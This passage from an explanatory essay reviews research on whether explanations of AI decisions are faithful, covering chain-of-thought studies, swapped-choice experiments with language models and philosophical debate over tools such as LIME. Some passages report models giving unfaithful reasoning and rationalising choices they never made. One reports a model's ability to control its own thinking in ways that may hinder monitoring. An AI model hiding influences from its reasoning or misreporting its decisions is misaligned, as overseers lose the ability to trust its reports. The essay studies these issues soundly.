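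At the strongest setting on the same questions, pushes towards a tool reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned first and 29% when it did not. The difference may be partly because the researchers pushed at every step, so longer reasoning gave the push more chances to take effect.

Cox and colleagues also tried one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and found that their pushes hardly affected its answers. They suggest that reasoning models may rely more on the reasoning they write. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their pushing experiments because its design requires a different technique, so Cox and colleagues' method may not have suited it.

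Researchers have less evidence of this kind about larger models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B evaluate sources. The models responded to how scientific a source's methods sounded but ignored whether its statistics were possible. They ignored this whether the chain of thought was on or off. The study concludes that the problem arises before the reasoning begins, but the result would look the same if the models never checked the numbers at any stage.

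### Problems that need the reasoning

If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, it did not have the solution beforehand. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, chose three kinds of puzzle, including date calculations, that Qwen3-4B solved less than 20% of the time without a chain of thought and more than 90% of the time with one. They measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning with this formula:

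necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Here p is the probability that the model gives its answer after its reasoning, and q is the probability that it gives the same answer without reasoning. Necessity is about 0.91 if p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, and zero if p and q are equal.

Reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer can still be unfaithful, for example by leaving out a hint that also affected the answer. Researchers have trained models to do as well with meaningless dots as with written reasoning, so the text may help mainly by giving the model more steps in which to calculate.

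Reasoning can be unnecessary without being unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model already strongly favoured an answer, reasoning usually did not change it, whereas unfaithfulness on its own was more likely when the model's preference was weak.

Most of these experiments used models that are small or more than a year old. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its own thinking. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model with this ability could leave an influence out of its reasoning, but the finding doesn't show how often that happens.

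### Macbeth buys a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models can accurately report what drives their choices. One of the researchers, Adam Morris, also led the study of people choosing homes and films, which used a similar method. The team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. They randomly assigned each customer weights for five attributes, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings. The training examples showed the customers' choices but never stated the weights.

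The researchers used each model's new choices on the customers' behalf to work out the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, where the model could not look back at those choices, they asked it how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model also could not guess the preferences by common sense, because they were random.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
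|---|---|---|
| Original model, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model that had learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice at accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the customers during practice, then tested them on the other half. Practice also improved reports about customers whose preferences the researchers had never taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had not merely memorised the right replies.

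Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with the average correlation of 0.80 for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose, because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the model's figure pools 500 attributes. The researchers don't claim that the models observe themselves. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes. Either way, the reports gave information about what affected the choices, unlike the account of carrying the one.

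### Swapped and missing choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the swapped-photograph experiment for 15 language models. Each model compared two AI-written responses, chose one and explained why. Wu then thanked it for choosing the response it had rejected and asked what made that one better. Nine models accepted the false choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Fifty people who did a similar task failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

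The models had an advantage because their earlier choice and explanation were still in their input. When Wu had them first state only their choice, without an explanation, four models accepted significantly more swaps. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught almost every swap. Wu concludes in the abstract that detection relies on "shallow text matching", but this is too broad because the effect appeared in only four of the 15 models.

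Models that did accept a swap could give reasons for the response they had originally rejected. DeepSeek-V3 first preferred response B because it at least tried to move towards a solution. After the swap, it praised response A for being focused and clear. Like people, models were more likely to accept a swap when their original preference was weak.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its earlier answer, but far less so when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

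A model can also give reasons for a secret choice that it made only when asked to reveal it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed models ten options and told them to choose one secretly. At that point every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so the models had not yet chosen a particular option. When later asked to name their choice, the models gave answers that varied across the ten options, and their explanations fitted the option they named. In a control test, the researchers put a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, and the models then gave that reason.

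## Does the human evidence count against explanations of models?

Shoppers praised the knit of stockings that were all identical, and a language model described carrying a 1 that it apparently never carried. Both cases seem to teach the same lesson, which we can set out as an argument:

1. People often give reasons that did not move them.
2. Neither they nor their listeners can detect this from how plausible the reasons sound.
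3. Many explanations of AI models also come from outside the process that made the decision, and people judge them by how plausible they sound.
4. So the plausibility of these explanations is no ground for trusting them.

The first premise is truer of some choices than others, since people who compared homes often knew what had mattered to them. But the argument depends more on the second premise, as a little probability shows. Once someone has found an explanation plausible, the odds that it is faithful are

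odds beforehand × (share of faithful explanations that sound plausible ÷ share of unfaithful ones that sound plausible).

If right and wrong explanations sound plausible equally often, the fraction is 1 and plausibility does not change the odds. For example, if a method of explanation is right nine times in ten, its plausible explanations are right nine times in ten, and so are its implausible ones. The swapped-photograph experiments are evidence about the fraction, because raters could hardly tell ordinary reasons from those that followed a swap. They are not evidence about the odds beforehand for a model, which depend on the method that produced the explanation. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that explanations of models are usually wrong.

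### What an explanation program can test

The third premise is the easiest to attack. When the split-brain patient P.S. explained why he had pointed to a shovel, he had only one past choice to work from and could not repeat it without the snow scene. But an explanation program can rerun a model's decision under different conditions as often as the model's owner allows.

Suppose a woman who earns €30,000 applies for a loan and the lender's model rejects her application. The model approves anyone who earns at least €25,000, except in her district, where the minimum is €35,000. The model is a black box, so the lender doesn't know these rules.

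The philosopher Will Fleisher explains how the explanation tool LIME would handle such a case in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022). It makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. In mathematical terms, it looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered application z, and g(z) is the formula's output. The weight π(z) is larger when z is more like the original application, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. The first term therefore measures how badly the formula imitates the model for applications like hers.

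Four copies with equal weights are enough to show the idea.

| Application | Lender's model | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|
| €30,000, her district | Refuse | 0.25 |
| €36,000, her district | Approve | 0.75 |
| €30,000, elsewhere | Approve | 0.75 |
| €36,000, elsewhere | Approve | 1.25 |

The best-fitting formula starts at 0.25 and adds 0.5 for every extra €6,000 of income and another 0.5 for living elsewhere. If a score of at least 0.5 means approval, the formula matches the model in all four cases. It also correctly identifies the district as a factor, although the model doesn't add up points. But it implies that she would need to earn €33,000, when she would need €35,000. One more query, at €34,000, would expose the mistake, because the formula predicts approval at that income but the model would refuse her.

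The third premise is therefore false of explanations that someone has tested this way. They may still contain errors, but the test gives readers a better reason to trust them than how plausible they sound.

Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and SHAP sometimes name different features as the most important for the same decision. Oh (2024) notes in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that researchers rarely have a correct answer to test them against. Oh also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods, including SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at working out how a neural network behaves. Methods designed for one specific question can do much better.

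A program can also vary only the facts it receives. If the lender's form records a branch number instead of a district, the explanation may name the branch, and the applicant may not realise that it stands for the district. A test also helps only people who know its result. An applicant who is told just "Your income was too low" has to judge that reason by how it sounds. So does someone reading a language model's explanation of its own answer, unless someone changes the input and compares the results, as researchers did with hints.

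### Whether the argument needs people at all

The conclusion can be supported without the first two premises, because there is direct evidence about both models and readers. Some saliency maps looked convincing even when the network's weights were random, so a convincing map need not reflect what a network has learned. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which "placebo" explanations, which gave no insight into the software's recommendations, could inspire about as much trust as real ones.

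Evidence of this kind is better than an analogy with people, because the analogy is loose. People's explanations can be distorted by forgetting or by a wish to protect their reputations, whereas LIME produces explanations by minimising a sum of squared errors. Rudin's case against surrogates doesn't rely on psychology either.

The comparison is more useful for language models, because they may learn to explain themselves by imitating people's explanations. Researchers suggested this as the reason a model falsely reported that it had carried the 1. But this is still a hypothesis about how false reports arise, and the researchers had to look inside the model to find out that the report was false.

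### A double standard?

The evidence that people rationalise can also support accepting explanations of models. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People are often wrong about their own motives, but we still accept their explanations. Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should be enough for software.

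They base this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining what a system does as if it had beliefs and aims. A lender could say "The system judged that you could not afford the repayments" without describing any calculation. In later work, Zerilli adds that the explanations should let people predict the software's decisions at least as accurately as human decision-makers' explanations let people predict theirs. This condition rules out explanations that are merely plausible, but only if somebody measures how accurate both sets of predictions are.

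The argument is also incomplete, because if people and software are equally opaque, we could treat them alike by demanding more of people. American courts do this when they refuse to consider reasons an agency first offers in litigation, and investigators do it when they compare how an employer treats similar applicants.

Other philosophers defend a higher standard for software, at least in some situations. When a machine fails because of a technical detail, a description of its apparent aims won't explain the failure. If the lender's program had read a blank box as an income of zero, "It judged that you could not afford the repayments" would not help the engineer fix the error. Privacy may be another reason, because people, unlike credit models, have a right to keep some of their thoughts to themselves.

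Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, rely on the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Judges may be unable to discover what really moved them, so appeal courts only ask whether the stated reasons support the ruling. A lender can discover what produced its model's decision if it uses a model simple enough to read. Courts have no such option with judges, so this seems a good answer to the charge of a double standard.

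### Reasons that people live up to

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects the claim that people and software are equally opaque. Studies show that people are often wrong about their motives, but people could still sometimes be more transparent than software. The later experiments on homes and films strengthen this objection.

Peters's main argument is that people tend to bring their later decisions into line with the reasons they have given. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with no experience, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, and she will tend to avoid this by following the reason she gave. That reason may have been false when she gave it, but it can become a fairly good guide to how she will choose next time. Philosophers call this "mindshaping", because describing one's own mind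 helps to shape it.

An explanation program does not make the model it explains act on the reasons given. In Peters's example, software that predicts reoffending uses ethnicity, but the explanation program gives age as the reason because the two are correlated. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A person who gave the same false reason might start to pay attention to age.

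Peters supports this with follow-up studies of choice blindness, in which people kept the preferences they had mistakenly defended. These studies are evidence that stated reasons can influence later choices, but, as Peters accepts, that influence doesn't make the reasons true of the first choice. For example, if a recruiter starts to care about experience a week after giving it as the reason for a rejection, that doesn't help the rejected applicant.

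He also argues that people must usually live up to their reasons, because accusations of inconsistency are rare. That rarity is much weaker evidence, because people have to see more than one decision to notice an inconsistency. None of the 70 rejected women in the earlier example could have spotted the firm's inconsistency from her own letter. Peters says his argument works best where colleagues regularly check each other's decisions, and it may not work at all where they don't.

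The contrast with software is also weaker for language models, because a reason the model gives becomes part of the input for its next answer in the conversation and may influence it. Peters was writing about separate explanation programs, which usually don't change the model. He warns that people may trust such programs too much because they are used to explanations from people, who can be held to their word. He recommends telling people about this difference, but acknowledges that doing so could make them distrust accurate software.

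### Insincere or merely simplified

Babic and Cohen call explanations from tools such as LIME "insincere-by-design", though they do not mean that the software intends to deceive anyone. They compare such a tool to a court clerk whose judge has refused a prisoner parole. When the prisoner asks why, the clerk looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. If all the successful prisoners had worn blue T-shirts, an explanation based on the T-shirts would have fitted the decisions equally well.

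The clerk is like someone who fits a surrogate model to old records. LIME can give stronger evidence because it can change the colour of the shirt and run the decision again. If the result stays the same, the colour made no difference.

Their other objection is harder to answer. They imagine a law school that uses a neural network to select students by their grades and test scores. A straight line approximates the network well for average applicants, but it puts the grade average needed by someone with a very high test score at about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4. A student who relied on the line would waste a year, much as the loan applicant would if she waited until she earned €33,000.

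LIME can reduce such errors by fitting a new line for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen see this refitting as more evidence of insincerity. Someone who says "I don't date men under six feet" and then goes out with a shorter man was not giving the real reason. Similarly, two rejected applicants who compared their explanations might find that neither described the rule the school applied.

A true explanation of one student's result misleads only if a school presents it as a general rule. A lender that uses LIME should therefore say that its explanation covers only applications similar to the one being explained, and report how accurately it predicted the model's decisions on them.

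Fleisher defends such explanations by comparing them with scientific models. He calls the charge made by Babic, Cohen and others the "rationalization objection" and sets it out in three premises: the explaining model calculates differently from the black box, it sometimes gives a different answer, and an explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts the first two and rejects the third.

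The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It falsely assumes that the molecules do not interact, and its predictions are slightly wrong. Students who learn it still come to understand something about gases. Biologists have used a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the benefit of returning a favour.

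Fleisher thinks that LIME simplifies in similar ways. It replaces an incomprehensible calculation with a short formula, and it sets unimportant features to zero, just as the gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero. It also concentrates on small changes, which an applicant is more likely to be able to make. In one well-known demonstration, LIME revealed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. The explanation left out almost everything else about the program, but it showed that the program would fail on other pictures.

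This shows that an explanation can be valuable despite some inaccuracies, but not that any particular explanation is. A simplification helps only if it preserves the pattern that someone wants to understand. The earlier surrogate didn't preserve it, because it named a defendant's group when the model used only prior arrests. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails because they can measure the pressure of real gases. Fleisher accepts that explanations of models need similar support and that good ones may be fairly rare at present, but he claims that nothing in principle prevents them from providing understanding.

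### Useful in the clinic and the laboratory

Hatherley and colleagues defend these explanations by pointing to their results. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw maps of the areas that had influenced the software. They became more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed.

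Other studies that Hatherley and colleagues cite found that explanations could make people rely too heavily on software, or make a person and a program perform worse together. The benefit therefore has to be measured for each tool and task. Better diagnosis is a good reason to use a tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting, which marked random words, would also have improved people's decisions.

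Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining explanations with information about how the company designed the system, what data it used and where the system is known to fail. This gives doctors grounds for their decisions that don't depend on any one explanation being right.

Oh makes a similar case for science, where researchers often want to understand a disease or a material rather than the model. If an explanation suggests that a certain gene matters, they can test the gene in a laboratory. The suggestion may prove correct even if the explanation misdescribed the model. A refused borrower, however, is asking about the lender's model, and no experiment on the wider world will answer her question.

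### Asking for a justification instead

If the operative reason is so hard to find, a lender could stop looking for it and defend the decision on other grounds. Babic and Cohen discuss a proposal of this kind by Gillian Hadfield. In her example, a bank that doesn't know why its model refused someone a loan can still justify the refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, even if that wasn't the operative reason.

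Babic and Cohen (2023) thought this was not enough. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says the gap between the planes had grown too large. Either would be a good reason, but the second pilot now expects the leader not to slow down in cloud, and the planes may collide. A false reason can also hide discrimination. A judge might give Black defendants longer sentences and cite their lack of remorse, while overlooking the same lack in white defendants.

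Three years later, Babic and Cohen argued for justification themselves in *Justifiability and AI* (2026), written with the ethicist Julian Savulescu. They still think tools such as LIME fail to provide operative reasons. But they doubt simple models can replace the largest black boxes, so they propose asking whether people can morally defend a system's decisions. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials showed that it relieves pain. Conversely, a fully transparent system for allocating kidneys would lose people's trust if it marked down patients who drove red sports cars.

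Their proposal requires a respectable reason in each case, and it also covers the process and the overall pattern of decisions. They imagine a waiting list on which 50 older white patients in poor health all rank above 50 younger Black patients in good health. The reason for one patient's position might sound acceptable, but the list as a whole would be very hard to defend. This answers much of their earlier worry about the judge, because comparing the judge's sentences would reveal a pattern that was not visible in any single judgment.

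However, a lender cannot justify a rule that it doesn't know its model follows. If the model requires an extra €10,000 of income in one district, someone has to discover this before the lender can defend it. The lender could compare its refusals by district, or change the district on some applications and run the model again. Justifying the rule therefore requires evidence of how the model behaves, though not an account of its inner workings. The applicant also won't learn from a justification what to change before she applies again.

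### What the refused applicant would get

The positions require different things of a lender whose model refused the woman on €30,000. Hatherley and colleagues wrote about medicine, and their row in the table applies their argument to lending.

| Position | What the lender should provide | Would she learn about the district? |
|---|---|---|
| Zerilli and colleagues | A reason of the kind a loan officer would give, if it predicts decisions as well as loan officers' reasons do | Not necessarily |
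| Peters | A warning that nothing makes the model keep to the reasons it appears to give | No |
| Hatherley and colleagues | An explanation, with information about how the lender built and tested the model | Only if the tests covered it |
| Fleisher | A simplified account of what influenced the decision, with evidence that it is accurate for applications like hers | Yes, if the program varied the district |
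| Babic and Cohen | The rule that the model applied, which normally means using a simpler model | Yes |
| Hadfield | Any legitimate reason that fits the facts | No |
| Babic and colleagues | A moral defence of the decision and of the pattern of refusals | Only if the lender compared districts |

"Your income was too low" could satisfy Hadfield, and it is partly true, because an income of €35,000 would have been enough. But a neighbour across the district boundary could borrow with an income of €25,000. Fleisher would probably not accept the answer on its own. He writes that when a lender cites an applicant's income, income had better be what really caused the decision.

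She needs to know about the district to challenge the refusal, and she needs the correct figure to decide whether to apply again. The lender could meet both needs without examining the model's internal workings, by changing her district and income separately and reporting how the model's output responded. An independent body with access to the model could check the answers.

A regulator could also hold the lender to its explanation. If the lender told her that €33,000 would be enough, it would have to approve her at that figure, provided nothing else had changed. The explanation would then constrain later decisions, as Peters thinks people's reasons do, and the lender would bear the consequences if the explanation approximated the model poorly.
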